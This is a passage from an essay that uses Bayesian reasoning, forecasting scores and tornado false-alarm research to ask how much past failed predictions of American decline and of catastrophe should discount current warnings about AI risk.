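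### What saved America last time

Friedberg asked why earlier predictions of decline had failed. In The American Interest, he admitted that people who hoped for lasting American primacy, himself included, found the outcome of the 1980s debate reassuring. But he quoted the standard warning to investors, "Past performance is no guarantee of future results," and argued that the conditions that let America recover after the Cold War might no longer exist.

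His history of the 1990s shows some of those conditions. The Soviet Union collapsed, Japan's asset bubble burst, Europe grew slowly, and information technology raised American productivity. The first three were failures by rivals rather than American successes, and the United States can't count on its next rival failing too.

Friedberg then assessed the arguments for decline current in 2009 and found some stronger than others. Russia, Germany, France and China never formed the coalition against American power that some experts had seen emerging during the Iraq dispute. He thought tighter defense budgets would result from political choices about taxes and spending, since the country could afford more. He took the spread of nuclear weapons more seriously, because it would make American forces harder to use in several regions.

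He also examined the assumptions behind the Goldman Sachs projection that China's economy would be the world's largest by about 2040. The bank's economists assumed that Chinese growth would slow smoothly, without a major crisis, and that American productivity would grow more slowly than in the past. Even if both assumptions held, the average Chinese person would have only about a third of the average American's income.

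Friedberg argued that a larger role for government in the economy, higher taxes, protectionism and limits on immigration would together slow American growth and help prove the declinists right. He thought it unwise to bet against American resilience, but equally mistaken to assume that resilience would prevent decline without effort.

Friedberg's caution may owe something to his earlier book, *The Weary Titan* (1988), about Britain between 1895 and 1905, when the leading power of the age really was in relative decline. Judging the present warning only by past warnings about America leaves out the British case.

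Conclusions about American primacy depend heavily on which cases are counted. Every wave of predictions that the United States would lose its primacy has failed so far. But Layne studied the great powers that had sought dominance since about 1500 and concluded that other states had always combined to defeat them. Neither set of cases gives a useful probability that the United States will lose its primacy in the next twenty years. The American cases come from one country that is still in first place, and the older ones suggest that primacy ends but don't show when.

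### Does a habit of pessimism make a claim false?

When people are disposed to see decline, their belief that the country is declining is weaker evidence that it is. If about six in ten Americans say their country is declining both before a decade of dominance and after a financial crisis, we can learn little about American power from their answer. But their disposition is no reason to think decline is less likely than the other evidence suggests.

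Suppose a writer who has predicted American decline for thirty years points out that China's share of world output has more than tripled. The figure is as reliable coming from him as from anyone else, and readers can look it up. But his disposition to see decline is a reason to check what he has left out. Edelman did this when he looked for American strengths and foreign weaknesses that the declinists had left out.

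The same check should apply to the anti-declinists. Edelman observes that declinists tend to be on the left and anti-declinists on the right, but he calls only declinism a persuasion. He had been a senior official in an administration committed to American primacy. The writers who celebrated an American empire in 2003 were at least as selective about evidence as the declinists who followed them.

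### When "this time is different" is a good answer

Taken alone, Friedberg's warning that past errors do not prove the next prediction wrong would excuse any failed forecaster, even an astrologer. The warning becomes useful when the forecaster has to explain why the earlier predictions failed and show that the reason no longer applies.

Japan's much smaller population was one obstacle that China does not face. But forecasters also went wrong about Japan by assuming that its boom would last, and O'Neill's date of 2027 for China relied on the same assumption. A reader could therefore take warnings about China more seriously than the old ones about Japan and still distrust the dates given for China. Someone who says that AI differs from earlier false alarms should likewise explain which reasons for the earlier errors no longer apply and which still do.

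Layne's change of argument shows how hard it can be to judge such an explanation. He had predicted for more than fifteen years that other states would combine against the United States, but in 2009 he put more weight on deficits. He argued that they might end the dollar's role as the main reserve currency, and that the country would then have to reduce its military commitments abroad. In 2012 he published an article called "This Time It's Real".

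Layne named a new cause that others could check, and so far the dollar has kept its position. He was entitled to change his argument when the first one failed, but when a forecaster keeps giving new reasons for the same conclusion, readers have grounds to suspect that he reached it before finding reasons for it.

Phenomenal World applies a similar test to the optimists. It doubts that the conditions for the renewal Huntington expected still hold, citing political repression and a decade of protectionism that led to "Liberation Day", President Trump's announcement of sweeping tariffs in April 2025.

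Friedberg also listed protectionism among the dangers in 2009, so at least one of the conditions he named has worsened. Yet the United States still has the world's largest economy at market exchange rates. The damage may take longer to appear, or open trade may matter less to American power than Friedberg thought.

### How their views changed

Several people in this debate later moved toward the other side. Edelman cites Huntington's 1999 essay "The Lonely Superpower" and says Huntington became more open to declinism toward the end of his life. The journalist James Fallows moved in the opposite direction. He had predicted Japan's rise, but by 2010 he was questioning whether America was in decline.

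Edelman had become more worried by 2017. In *Why Is the World So Unsettled?*, published by the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments, he and the historian Hal Brands described a "gradual but unmistakable erosion" of American and Western primacy. They still thought true multipolarity was many years away, if it ever came. In 2015 American output was more than $7 trillion larger than China's, and the United States spent about three times as much on defense. But the American share of world military spending had fallen from 42 percent in 2004 to about 34 percent.

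America's allies had declined more. Between 1994 and 2015, the share of world output held by its main allies in Europe and the Asia-Pacific region fell from 47 to 39 percent, and their share of military spending fell from 35 to 25 percent. The German army shrank from 240,000 people in 1997 to 63,000. Over roughly the same period, China's share of world military spending rose from 2.2 to 12.2 percent. These figures weakened Edelman's 2010 argument that alliances were among America's advantages.

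He had also become less confident that Americans wanted to lead. In 2010 he had expected them to choose continued leadership if they had to decide. Brands and Edelman cited a 2013 poll in which 52 percent said the United States should mind its own business internationally. In 2016 the country elected Donald Trump, who had called its alliances obsolete.

Brands and Edelman acknowledged that earlier predictions of an American retreat had repeatedly been wrong, but they still thought American policy was more uncertain than it had been for at least a generation. Their argument was the one Friedberg had made in 2009, except that they could name a condition that had weakened, namely the support of voters and the president for America's role in the world.

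In later interviews Edelman continued to combine alarm with proposals for recovery. The two halves of Conversations with Bill Kristol's *Eric Edelman II* (2018) are titled "Gathering Storms" and "Restoring American Leadership". In Conversations with Bill Kristol's *Eric Edelman December 2024* (2024), he could not recall a change of administration with so much unsettled abroad. The closest comparison he could find was the winter of 1980–81, near the end of an earlier wave of declinism. But much of the upheaval he described had hurt America's adversaries, and he said that Iran had never been weaker, so the danger to the United States did not necessarily mean that it was in decline.

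In 2026, Friedberg was mainly concerned with American policy. In Conversations with Bill Kristol's *Aaron Friedberg on Fallout from the China Summit* (2026), he said that China was working to become the dominant power in the international system. He did not think that year's war with Iran had decisively changed US-China relations, although he believed Beijing saw it as a net gain. He could not tell what the American strategy was "or even if we have one". In 2009 he had warned that resilience would not protect the country without effort, and he now doubted that its leaders were making a coherent effort.

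## How much a run of false alarms should lower belief in the next warning

Edelman and Friedberg agreed that the declinists' past errors did not make the next warning false, but neither said how much those errors should lower belief in it. A listener can calculate this using probability theory, but first has to estimate how often the person giving the warning would have given it if there were no danger.

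### What one warning is worth

Bayes' rule is the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence. Suppose a listener gives some danger a prior of 5 percent (the figure is only an illustration). An adviser warns in 90 percent of the cases where such a danger is real, and also in some share *f* of the harmless cases. In 1,000 cases of this kind, 50 dangers are real, and the adviser warns of 45 of them. The other 950 cases are harmless, and the adviser warns in 950 × *f* of those. After a warning, the probability that the danger is real is therefore

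45 / (45 + 950*f*).

| Share of harmless cases with a warning (*f*) | Warnings in 1,000 cases | Real dangers among them | Belief after a warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 140 | 45 | 32% |
| 60% | 615 | 45 | 7.3% |
| 90% | 900 | 45 | 5% |

The calculation is shorter in odds. A probability of 5 percent means odds of 1 to 19. The listener multiplies these odds by the *likelihood ratio*, which is the probability of a warning if the danger is real divided by the probability of a warning if it is not. If the adviser warns in 90 percent of real dangers and 10 percent of harmless cases, the ratio is 9, and the odds become 9 to 19, a probability of 32 percent. If the adviser warns in 90 percent of both, the ratio is 1 and the odds don't change.

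So when an adviser always warns, a warning leaves the listener with their prior probability of the threat, which is not zero. Scott Alexander missed this when he dismissed the claims about President Biden's decline. Rigos, Mohlin and Ronchi (2019) get the same result from a model of emergency evacuations in *The Cry Wolf Effect in Evacuation*. In their model, an authority sees a signal, for instance from a smoke detector, and decides whether to order people out of a building. The people inside see only the order. If the authority gives the order whatever the signal, hearing it doesn't change how likely they think a real threat is.

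Like a smoke detector, a good adviser gives many false alarms when the danger is rare. Even if the adviser warns in only 10 percent of harmless cases, 95 of every 140 warnings (68 percent) are false. Yet each new warning should make the listener more than six times as confident that the danger is real.

### Learning from a run of false alarms

Listeners rarely know *f* and have to infer it from the adviser's record. Suppose a listener thinks the adviser is equally likely to be selective, warning in 10 percent of harmless cases, or alarmist, warning in 90 percent of them. Either type would warn of 90 percent of real dangers. Before the adviser has a record, a warning raises the listener's belief in the danger from 5 to 8.7 percent.

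Then the adviser gives a false alarm. An alarmist is nine times as likely as a selective adviser to do that, so the listener is now 90 percent sure the adviser is an alarmist. The next warning raises belief only to 5.5 percent, and after a second false alarm a warning raises it to 5.05 percent. The first false alarm removes most of the adviser's credibility, so later ones make little difference. After the seventh, a warning still leaves belief slightly above 5 percent.

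Each harmless case in which the adviser kept quiet is nine times as likely to come from a selective adviser, so it cancels one false alarm. After seven false alarms and seven correct silences, a new warning again raises belief to 8.7 percent. Lists of failed predictions leave out the silences, so nobody can calculate *f* from them.

Somebody predicts American decline nearly every year, so readers learn almost nothing from the fact that somebody is predicting it now. They learn more when the warning comes from a historian who has published no other in a forty-year career.

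### When belief should fall below the prior

A warning should lower a listener's belief in a danger only if the adviser warns more often when there is no danger than when there is. If an adviser warns in 30 percent of dangerous cases and 60 percent of harmless ones, a warning should lower the listener's estimate of the probability of danger from 5 percent to 2.6 percent. A firm that publicized imaginary hazards to distract customers from real ones might behave this way. Ordinary alarmists don't, because they warn at least as often when the danger is real.

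Silence can lower belief much further. If the adviser who warns in 90 percent of dangerous cases and 10 percent of harmless ones says nothing, the probability of danger drops from 5 percent to 0.6 percent. A constant alarmist is never silent, so listeners get neither this reassurance nor useful warnings.

The record can also lower the prior itself. In each false alarm the danger was absent, and if many similar dangers have failed to appear, dangers of that kind are probably rare. A town that has gone two centuries without a flood has some reason to think floods are uncommon there, whether or not anyone predicted one. But the cases have to be similar, and each should be counted only once. A critic who starts from a low prior because catastrophes are rare has already counted the catastrophes that didn't happen, and can't lower the estimate again because people had predicted them.

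Evidence about the danger itself is separate from the record of false alarms. If Gary Marcus is right that nobody has described a workable way for an AI to kill everyone, that is a reason to put the probability of catastrophe below the prior, and it would be just as good a reason if no earlier warning had been wrong.

### Seven misses at 10 percent and at 90 percent

So far the adviser has either warned or kept quiet, but many forecasters state a probability. The higher that probability, the more a run of false alarms counts against the forecaster. If a forecaster gives an event a probability *q* seven times, the forecasts are calibrated, and the outcomes are independent, the chance that the event never happens is (1 − *q*)⁷.

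| Stated probability | Chance of seven misses in a row |
|---|---|
| 10% | 48% |
| 25% | 13% |
| 50% | 0.8% |
| 90% | 1 in 10 million |

A forecaster who gave an event a 90 percent chance seven times and was wrong every time is not calibrated. But if the forecaster said 10 percent each time, and was right about the odds, there was still close to an even chance that the event would never happen in seven tries. Seven misses are also only weak evidence for a skeptic who thinks the event was impossible. They would be certain if the skeptic were right, which is only about twice as likely as they would be if the chance was 10 percent each time.

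Statisticians conventionally start to doubt a hypothesis when a result at least as extreme as the one observed would occur less than 5 percent of the time if the hypothesis were true. If forecasts of 10 percent are calibrated and independent, the chance of 28 misses in a row is 5.2 percent and the chance of 29 is 4.7 percent, so the forecasts start to look doubtful after about 29 misses. A forecaster who made one ten-year forecast at a time would take 290 years to reach that number.

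Few declinists stated a probability, so a reader has to guess which row of the table applies to them. Samuelson's "surely" about 1997 belongs near the bottom, and the failure of that prediction counts heavily against him. The National Intelligence Council's "could" about the dollar belongs much nearer the top. Bertrand Russell did give odds, three to one against humanity reaching the year 2000, and if they were calibrated, humanity had a one in four chance of surviving until then.

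### Laplace's rule of succession

The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace devised a simple way to get from a short record to a probability for the next case. If an event has happened *s* times in *n* cases, the chance that it happens next time is

(*s* + 1) / (*n* + 2).

For no successes in seven tries, that is 1/9, or 11 percent. The rule follows from Bayes' rule if, before seeing any cases, the listener considers every rate *r* between 0 and 1 equally likely. A rate of *r* produces seven misses with probability (1 − *r*)⁷, so the listener gives each rate that much weight and takes the average. With both integrals running from 0 to 1,

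∫ *r*(1 − *r*)⁷ d*r* / ∫ (1 − *r*)⁷ d*r* = (1/72) / (1/8) = 1/9.

The eleven percent result may surprise critics who cite the seven failed waves to dismiss AI warnings, because it is about the probability Evan Hubinger gave for human extinction, which they consider wildly alarmist. But the rule shouldn't be used to support or dismiss the warnings, because two of its assumptions are false here.

One assumption is that every rate was equally likely at the start. This makes the chance of the event one half before any evidence, and hardly anyone would give even odds to the end of American primacy within a decade, let alone to human extinction. Suppose the listener starts at 5 percent, as if she had already seen twenty cases and the event had happened in one. Seven more misses lower her estimate to one in 27, or 3.7 percent. If her 5 percent rests on a hundred earlier cases, with the event in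 five, the same seven misses lower it only to 4.7 percent. A short run of misses should therefore change a prior less when the reasons for it are firmer.

The other assumption is that the cases are independent. Using Joffe's five waves of declinism instead of Edelman's seven, Laplace's rule gives one in seven, or 14 percent. But the waves share authors and themes, and if they were the same mistake repeated, they should count as one miss, and the rule gives one in three, or 33 percent. A historian could defend any figure between 11 and 33 percent, depending on how they divide up the decades.

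Tornado warnings are a clearer example of misses that aren't independent. *The Crisis in the National Weather Service* (2026), a post on the Mike Smith Enterprises blog, which is critical of the agency, reports that the agency's St. Louis office issued 27 tornado warnings in a row one Monday and no tornado occurred. Nationally, about 69 percent of tornado warnings are false. If each of the 27 had independently had a 69 percent chance of being false, the chance of such a run would be about 1 in 22,000. The warnings much more likely had a common cause, since the same office was judging the same day's storms. The post blames another bad warning from that Monday on a side lobe, a type of false radar echo. A St. Louis resident would have good reason to distrust a 28th warning that day, but much less reason to distrust one the following spring.

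### Can a 10 percent forecast be wrong?

Mueller's joke about being "90 percent right" contains a serious complaint, that no outcome can refute a forecast of 10 percent. This is nearly true of a single forecast. A decade without a catastrophe favors a forecast of zero over a forecast of 10 percent, but only by a ratio of 10 to 9.

Forecasters can still be scored on many such forecasts, usually with the Brier score, which the American meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. The scorer writes 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, subtracts the stated probability, squares the difference, and averages the squares over all the forecasts. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 10 percent scores 0.01 if the event does not happen and 0.81 if it does. Someone who knows nothing about the events can score 0.25 by always saying 50 percent.

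The squaring rewards honesty. If the real probability is *p* and the forecaster says *q*, the expected score is

*p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*² = *p*(1 − *p*) + (*q* − *p*)².

The forecaster can't change *p*(1 − *p*), which reflects how uncertain the event is. The other term reaches its minimum of zero when *q* equals *p*. A forecaster who believes the chance is 10 percent therefore expects the best score from reporting 10 percent, and a worse one from exaggerating the number to get attention or lowering it to look sensible.

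A score on one forecast reveals very little about who is the better forecaster. Suppose an event has a 10 percent chance of happening, and one forecaster says 10 percent while a rival says 1 percent. Nine times out of ten nothing happens, and the rival gets the better score despite being wrong by a factor of ten. A hundred such events give a better test. If ten of them happen, the forecaster who said 10 percent averages 0.090 and the rival 0.098, where lower is better. If only one happens, the averages are 0.018 and 0.010, and the rival was closer to the truth. One event or none in a hundred would be very strong evidence against the 10 percent forecasts, because if they were calibrated, so few events would occur in only about one set of a hundred out of 3,000.

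Presidential elections show how slowly such evidence can accumulate. *Assessing the Reliability of Probabilistic US Presidential Election Forecasts May Take Decades* (Grimmer, Knox and Westwood, 2024) concludes that elections are too rare for anyone to have the data needed to evaluate forecasts that give each candidate a percentage chance of winning. The conclusion is quoted in *Why are we making probabilistic election forecasts?* (2024), a post on a Columbia University statistics blog. At one election every four years, collecting 29 outcomes takes more than a century. Results from the fifty states add some information, but less than fifty separate elections would, because similar states tend to shift in the same direction.

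Forecasts of human extinction are even worse for building a track record, because there is only one planet and the forecasts for it overlap. A forecaster can still build one on smaller, nearer-term questions if they are precise enough. Many old long-range forecasts are too vague. Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* gives the example of a 1964 prediction of a central data store with "wide access", which came true in different decades depending on whether "wide" means access for thousands or billions of people.

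Critics who put the risk of extinction at 1 percent, or at zero, are just as hard to test as Hubinger.

### When to act on a doubtful warning

The household that gets up for a 2 percent chance of fire is following a general rule. Suppose a precaution costs *C* and would prevent a loss of *L*, and the danger has probability *p*. Without the precaution, the expected loss is *pL*. The precaution is worth its cost when *pL* is greater than *C*, or

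*p* > *C* / *L*.

Most precautions prevent only part of the loss, so *L* should include only that part. In Rigos and colleagues' model of evacuations, people should leave only if their belief in the threat exceeds the cost of leaving divided by the harm that leaving would avert. An employee who would lose an afternoon's pay and might still be hurt on the stairs needs a stronger warning than one who can walk out of a ground-floor door.

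The adviser's record matters only if a warning can move the listener's belief across this threshold. If her prior is 5 percent and a precaution costs 2 percent of the loss it prevents, she should take it even if her adviser always warns, or if nobody warns her. If it costs 20 percent of the loss, a warning from the adviser with few false alarms is enough, because it raises her belief to 32 percent. A warning from the adviser who warns in 60 percent of harmless cases raises it only to 7.3 percent, so she should do nothing. If the precaution costs half the loss, a warning from any one of the three advisers would be too weak to justify it.

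A critic who has shown that AI researchers would warn of catastrophe no matter what still has to say how likely catastrophe is before counting their warnings, and what we would give up by taking the proposed precautions.

### Tornado warnings

Most tornado warnings from the US National Weather Service are false alarms. *Reflecting on a Decade of Formalized Tornado Emergencies* (Wolff, Goodnight and colleagues, 2025) gives a *false-alarm ratio*, the share of warnings that no tornado follows, of 0.69 for all tornado warnings. The Service issued 3,014 tornado warnings in 2025, according to *From Vision to Value* (Graham, 2026). If that ratio held in 2025, about 2,100 of those warnings were false alarms.

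That is very close to the 68 percent for the adviser who raises belief from 5 to 32 percent. A tornado warning is even more informative, because it raises the chance of a tornado within the next hour in any one part of a county from almost zero on an ordinary afternoon to nearly one in three.

Even so, the chance for any one house is much lower, because a tornado usually crosses only a small part of the warned area. Suppose it would hit 1 house in 100. A family that hears the warning then has a 0.3 percent chance of being hit. Sheltering takes half an hour, so it is worthwhile if being caught in the open by a tornado would be more than about 320 times as bad as losing half an hour, or worse than losing roughly a week. Nearly everyone would give up half an hour to avoid that risk, at least if they have somewhere safe to go.

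The National Weather Service aims to keep false alarms to 71 percent or less of its tornado warnings. It met that goal in nine of the twelve years examined in *Independent Evaluation of the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration's National Weather Service* (Bewley, Brinson and colleagues, 2025), a report for the Commerce Department's inspector general. But it kept missing its goals for detecting tornadoes and for warning people early enough. The evaluators couldn't establish why both had become worse after 2011, but they cite research suggesting that forecasters became more reluctant to warn after the deadly tornadoes of that spring, including the one that hit Joplin, Missouri. Forecasters issued fewer warnings and gave slightly fewer false alarms, but more tornadoes arrived without a warning and people had less time to take shelter.

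Unless forecasters get better instruments or knowledge, they can reduce false alarms only by missing more disasters. This is true of warnings about tornadoes or anything else.

Forecasters can do better by grading their warnings. The Weather Service reserves the phrase "tornado emergency" for storms that threaten catastrophic damage, and uses it in fewer than 1 percent of its tornado warnings. Wolff and colleagues examined all 89 emergencies from 2014 to 2023 and found only three without a tornado, a false-alarm ratio of 0.03. A low ratio is expected because forecasters are supposed to have confirmation of a tornado before they declare an emergency. All three false alarms also came from one storm in Arkansas, so they count as one mistake if we count by storm. Straight-line winds and poor visibility probably led people there to mistakenly report tornado damage.

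But a tornado emergency is meant to announce a catastrophic tornado, so it can also be scored on whether one occurs. If an emergency counts as correct only when the tornado reaches at least the second-highest of the six grades on the damage scale, the false-alarm ratio is 69 percent, the same as for ordinary warnings. For the same 89 alerts, a critic of the Weather Service could correctly cite 69 percent and a defender 3 percent. The declinists' scores likewise depend on whether they were predicting collapse or a smaller American lead.

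### Do people stop listening?

Researchers have looked for signs that false tornado warnings lead people to ignore real ones, as in the fable of the boy who cried wolf. In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, Simmons and Sutter (2009) compared casualties from 1986 to 2004 in parts of the United States with higher and lower false-alarm ratios. Holding other factors constant, they found that tornadoes killed and injured more people where false alarms were more common. An increase of one standard deviation in the ratio, roughly the typical difference between an area and the average, raised expected deaths by 12 to 29 percent and expected injuries by 14 to 32 percent.

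A later survey of 804 residents of counties that had received tornado warnings produced conflicting results (Trainor et al., 2015). Where false alarms were more common, people were less likely to take protective action, which supports Simmons and Sutter. But a county's actual false alarm ratio did not predict how common its residents thought false alarms were. False alarms seem unlikely to make people complacent if people don't notice how common they are, so the ratio may reflect some other difference between the counties.

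*Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019) found that neither a county's actual false-alarm ratio for tornado warnings nor its number of warnings predicted whether people took protective action. The paper used four surveys of 4,162 people in total in the Southeast, where false alarms are especially common. About 30 percent of the respondents with available data lived in counties where every tornado warning over five years had been false. Respondents believed that warnings were more accurate than they were. Those who *thought* false alarms were frequent were more likely to take shelter, the opposite of a cry-wolf effect. Perhaps people who pay close attention to the weather notice more false alarms and also take more precautions.

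Experiments have not settled the question. Psychologists at the University of Washington tested how false alarms affect people's willingness to take precautions against bad weather. PreventionWeb presented their results as the first evidence that false alarms contribute to people ignoring weather warnings. Lim and colleagues cite an experiment by LeClerc and Joslyn, apparently the same one, as showing that a lower false-alarm ratio made no significant difference to compliance. Both descriptions could be fair if the effect is small. The Washington researchers also found that warnings worked best when they included a probability. That makes sense, because someone told there is a 30 percent chance of bad weather has not been misled if none comes.

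People may also stay at home for reasons unrelated to trust. Demuth, Vickery and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Warning Compliance and Complacency by Examining How People Manage Risk*, interviewed 23 survivors of two tornadoes that killed 16 people in southern Georgia on one day in January 2017. The local weather office had issued more than 25 tornado warnings that day. The survivors had followed the threat closely and tried to respond to it, but many had nowhere safe to go. Most of the dead were in two parks of manufactured homes, neither of which had a storm shelter.

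In some places, people have lost trust in warnings. In the town of Carnation, where an emergency siren has repeatedly gone off by mistake, a resident told Nautilus that she would now wait and try to find out whether the alarm was real, though she added that waiting was probably the wrong decision. It is reasonable for her to believe the siren less, but if the emergency is one that leaves little time to escape, even that weaker belief is enough reason to leave.

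Simmons and Sutter measured deaths rather than relying on what people say they did or would do, but the surveys cover the behavior that is supposed to connect false alarms with deaths. Together, the studies make a modest cry-wolf effect plausible in some places, but they don't support the idea that people simply stop listening after enough false alarms. Even a modest effect is a reason for forecasters to limit their warnings. *Socio-meteorology* (2021), which reviews this dispute before modeling flood warnings, cites an argument that the thresholds of real warning systems can be justified only by taking the effect into account. If the only harm from a false alarm were half an hour in the basement, forecasters should warn far more often than they do.

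These studies describe how people react to many false alarms, but none shows that people are right to ignore the source. The tornado figures suggest that it is sensible to keep sheltering even when two out of three warnings are false.

### When the possible loss is enormous

Under the rule *p* > *C* / *L*, the threshold shrinks toward zero as *L* grows, so a large enough loss seems to justify any precaution against any danger, however improbable. Philosophers call this reasoning Pascalian, after Blaise Pascal's argument that even a small chance of an infinite reward makes it rational to believe in God. If this reasoning applied to warnings of human extinction, the forecasters' record would be irrelevant, because no number of false alarms could bring the probability below the threshold.

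The consequence is less extreme with ordinary finite numbers. If a catastrophe would kill all 8 billion people, and a policy certain to prevent it would do as much harm as a million deaths, the policy would be justified at any probability of catastrophe above 1 in 8,000. If the policy had only a 1 percent chance of working, the threshold would rise to 1 in 80. So a warning must be much more credible to justify a policy that probably won't work, even when everyone's life is at stake. The threshold becomes absurdly small only when the calculation includes the vast numbers of people who might live in future centuries, in which case a one-in-a-billion danger could justify almost any sacrifice.

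One reply is that precautions can also have improbable but enormous consequences. Stopping AI research might prevent a discovery that would have saved humanity from a pandemic, or it might leave the technology to less careful developers. Anyone who counts remote possibilities of disaster from AI also has to count those from precautions. If the possible losses are about equally large, the decision again depends on which disaster is more probable.

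Anyone can make a threat bigger by describing it differently. If belief did not fall as stories became more extravagant, the person with the most extravagant story would control every decision. So the prior for a claim should fall as the numbers in it grow, when nothing else supports it. But nobody knows how quickly it should fall, and some real dangers, such as a large asteroid, do threaten everyone.

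Many people would rather treat probabilities below some cutoff as zero, as they do when they cross a street or board a plane. This is practical, but a thousand separate dangers, each just under the cutoff, can add up to a serious risk. There is also no agreed cutoff. Astral Codex Ten concedes that multiplying a 1 percent chance by the size of a disaster becomes Pascalian reasoning at some point, and that "nobody has a good theory of where the tails begin".

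Hubinger's 10 percent is far from any such point. People buy insurance against much less likely events without being called Pascalian. Critics who think the true figure is one in a million need evidence for that, and a list of false alarms can't provide it when the forecasts were for a 10 percent chance. But defenders of the warning shouldn't answer every doubt about the 10 percent by saying that even a tiny chance of extinction would be enough, because they would then be relying on the size of the loss instead of the estimate.

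## Which past warnings AI warnings should be compared with

A critic who cites false alarms to show that Hubinger's 10 percent is too high has to decide which alarms to count, and that choice heavily affects the conclusion. Existing lists mix warnings about famines, oil shortages, nuclear wars and the rise of Japan.

### What the critics' lists contain

Bailey names Bertrand Russell, the biologist Paul Ehrlich, S. Dillon Ripley of the Smithsonian Institution, and the petroleum geologist Colin Campbell. In 2002 Campbell forecast that oil production would peak around 2022 and that the consequences might include human extinction. Issues & Insights quotes Ehrlich, President Jimmy Carter and the climate campaigner Greta Thunberg. Mueller starts with gas warfare after the First World War, then covers nuclear war, Japan, China and terrorism. The fullest history is *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse*,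 an April 2026 essay in Palladium by Ben Landau-Taylor, who writes about society and industry. The table shows eight of the warnings these critics list.

| Warning | Prediction | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Stanley Baldwin, 1932 | The next war will wipe out European civilization | The war killed about 7 percent of Europeans, and civilization survived |
| Bertrand Russell, 1963 | Odds of three to one against human survival to 2000 | Humanity survived |
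| Paul Ehrlich, 1968 | Hundreds of millions will starve in the 1970s | Famines occurred, but on a far smaller scale |
| S. Dillon Ripley, 1970 | 75 percent of animal species will die out before 2000 | Nothing close to that happened |
| Jimmy Carter, 1977 | The world could use up its proven oil reserves by the end of the 1980s | Reserves grew |
| Hans Morgenthau, 1979 | The world is moving unavoidably toward nuclear war | No nuclear war so far |
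| Nuclear winter, 1980s | Soot from a nuclear war would block sunlight and starve billions | No nuclear war, so no test |
| Greta Thunberg, 2018 | Climate change will wipe out humanity unless fossil fuel use stops within five years | Fossil fuel use continues, and the sentence gives no date for extinction |

Of the eight warnings, only Baldwin's, Ehrlich's and Ripley's plainly failed. Russell gave odds, and Carter said "could". Carter was also talking about proven reserves, the oil that companies have already found and can profitably extract, and these reserves grow when companies explore. Morgenthau, a political scientist, set no date. Nuclear winter is a claim about what would follow a nuclear war, so decades without one can't refute it.

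Short quotations make some warnings look more alike than they were. Mueller uses a sentence from Baldwin, a former British prime minister, to illustrate the fear of chemical weapons, but the longer passage in Palladium shows that Baldwin was talking about aircraft. Issues & Insights opens by presenting "AI can kill us all by the end of the decade" as Coxon's own prediction, but Coxon had written that the people building AI believe it could.

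The critics also disagree about nuclear war. In *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom*, James Lewis of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, dismisses a long list of predicted catastrophes, including famine, overpopulation and peak oil. But he considers nuclear war a real threat to humanity's existence, and the only one that technology has created. If he is right, Russell and Morgenthau were warning about a real danger, even though the catastrophe did not happen. Their warnings still count as false alarms, but they don't show that people who fear extinction are imagining the danger.

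### A demand for apocalypses

Landau-Taylor's essay makes a better argument than a list of failed predictions, because he tries to explain why people keep expecting technology to destroy civilization. He finds almost no popular fear of this before the First World War. Victorian intellectuals worried that industry would run out of coal, but the public took little notice. After 1918, writers and politicians across the West began to predict that ever more powerful weapons would end civilization.

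After the Second World War the fears became more specific. People first expected nuclear explosions to destroy everything. Then they feared "cobalt bombs", whose fallout would stay lethal for years, an idea the physicist Leo Szilard popularized in 1950. Nobody built one, and the wind would have spread the fallout too unevenly to cover the Earth. In the 1980s the fear shifted to nuclear winter. Fears about industry changed in a similar way, from overpopulation to exhausted resources and pollution, and then to global warming.

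Palladium describes the same stages in each case. Intellectuals first identify something that would destroy civilization if it went far enough, and their reasoning is usually sound within its stated assumptions. Some then use looser arguments to describe how it could happen within a decade or two. Activists, journalists and novelists spread the vivid version without the qualifications. The public loses interest after twenty or thirty years, usually without anyone having refuted the original argument.

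If people will always fear some technological apocalypse, whether or not one is coming, then popular fear has a likelihood ratio close to 1, and fear of AI should barely change a listener's estimate of the chance of catastrophe. This argument doesn't require a complete count of past warnings, and it would hold even if a few of them had come true.

But the argument applies much more to how popular a fear is than to the reasons behind it. Landau-Taylor accepts this, and says people should judge each prediction on its technical merits. His history shows that popular fear responds to events. The fear began after industrial armies had killed millions, then shifted to nuclear weapons after Hiroshima and to AI after ChatGPT appeared in 2022. People were reacting to real increases in what technology could do, though these events didn't prove that civilization would end.

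He also lists dangers that never frightened the public much, including engineered pandemics and accidents with particle accelerators. He thinks these fit less well into a story about industrial civilization destroying itself through pride, and that the most effective activists chose other causes. If so, public calm is no better a guide to how serious a danger is than public fear, because a serious danger can lack a good story or a capable campaigner.

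His most useful criticism is that people who give these warnings go from "possible in principle" to "soon" without justifying the step. Enough radioactive cobalt spread evenly over the Earth would kill everyone outside a shelter, but that doesn't show that anyone will spread it. Someone who argues that a superintelligence could kill everyone likewise needs a separate argument that anyone will build one within ten years.

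### Coffee and halibut

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI, has compared fears of AI to old fears of coffee. Scott Alexander answered this kind of argument on Astral Codex Ten in 2024 by noting that someone once wrongly believed halibut were not fish, but nobody would conclude from this that AI is a fish. A mistaken fear of coffee is no more informative about AI unless some general rule connects the two.

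Alexander looked for such a rule and couldn't find one that fitted the critics' examples. If the rule is that new technologies usually turn out to be safe, overpopulation and global cooling don't belong on the list, because they aren't technologies. If the rule is that the world never ends, coffee doesn't belong, and neither does overpopulation, because the people who warned about it expected many deaths but not everyone's. The rule can't be that mass death never happens, because it happened in the Black Death, the Second World War and AIDS.

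He found the same weakness in an argument on his own side. The AI researcher Stuart Russell often points out that Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of nuclear chain reactions less than a day before Szilard worked out how to produce one. The story shows that a great physicist can be wrong about what is impossible, but it doesn't show that superintelligence is possible, just as the failed warnings about coffee don't show that AI is safe.

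Another reply is that many of the supposedly foolish warnings were partly right. algon33's *The doomers were right* points out that coffeehouses did become meeting places for revolutionaries, machines did put textile workers out of work, and books did reduce the value of memorizing long poems. The post concedes that the damage was smaller than people had feared and that the benefits were usually worth it. But its examples are as hand-picked as the critics', and it gives too little evidence for its claim that television and the internet destroyed people's ability to read complex works.

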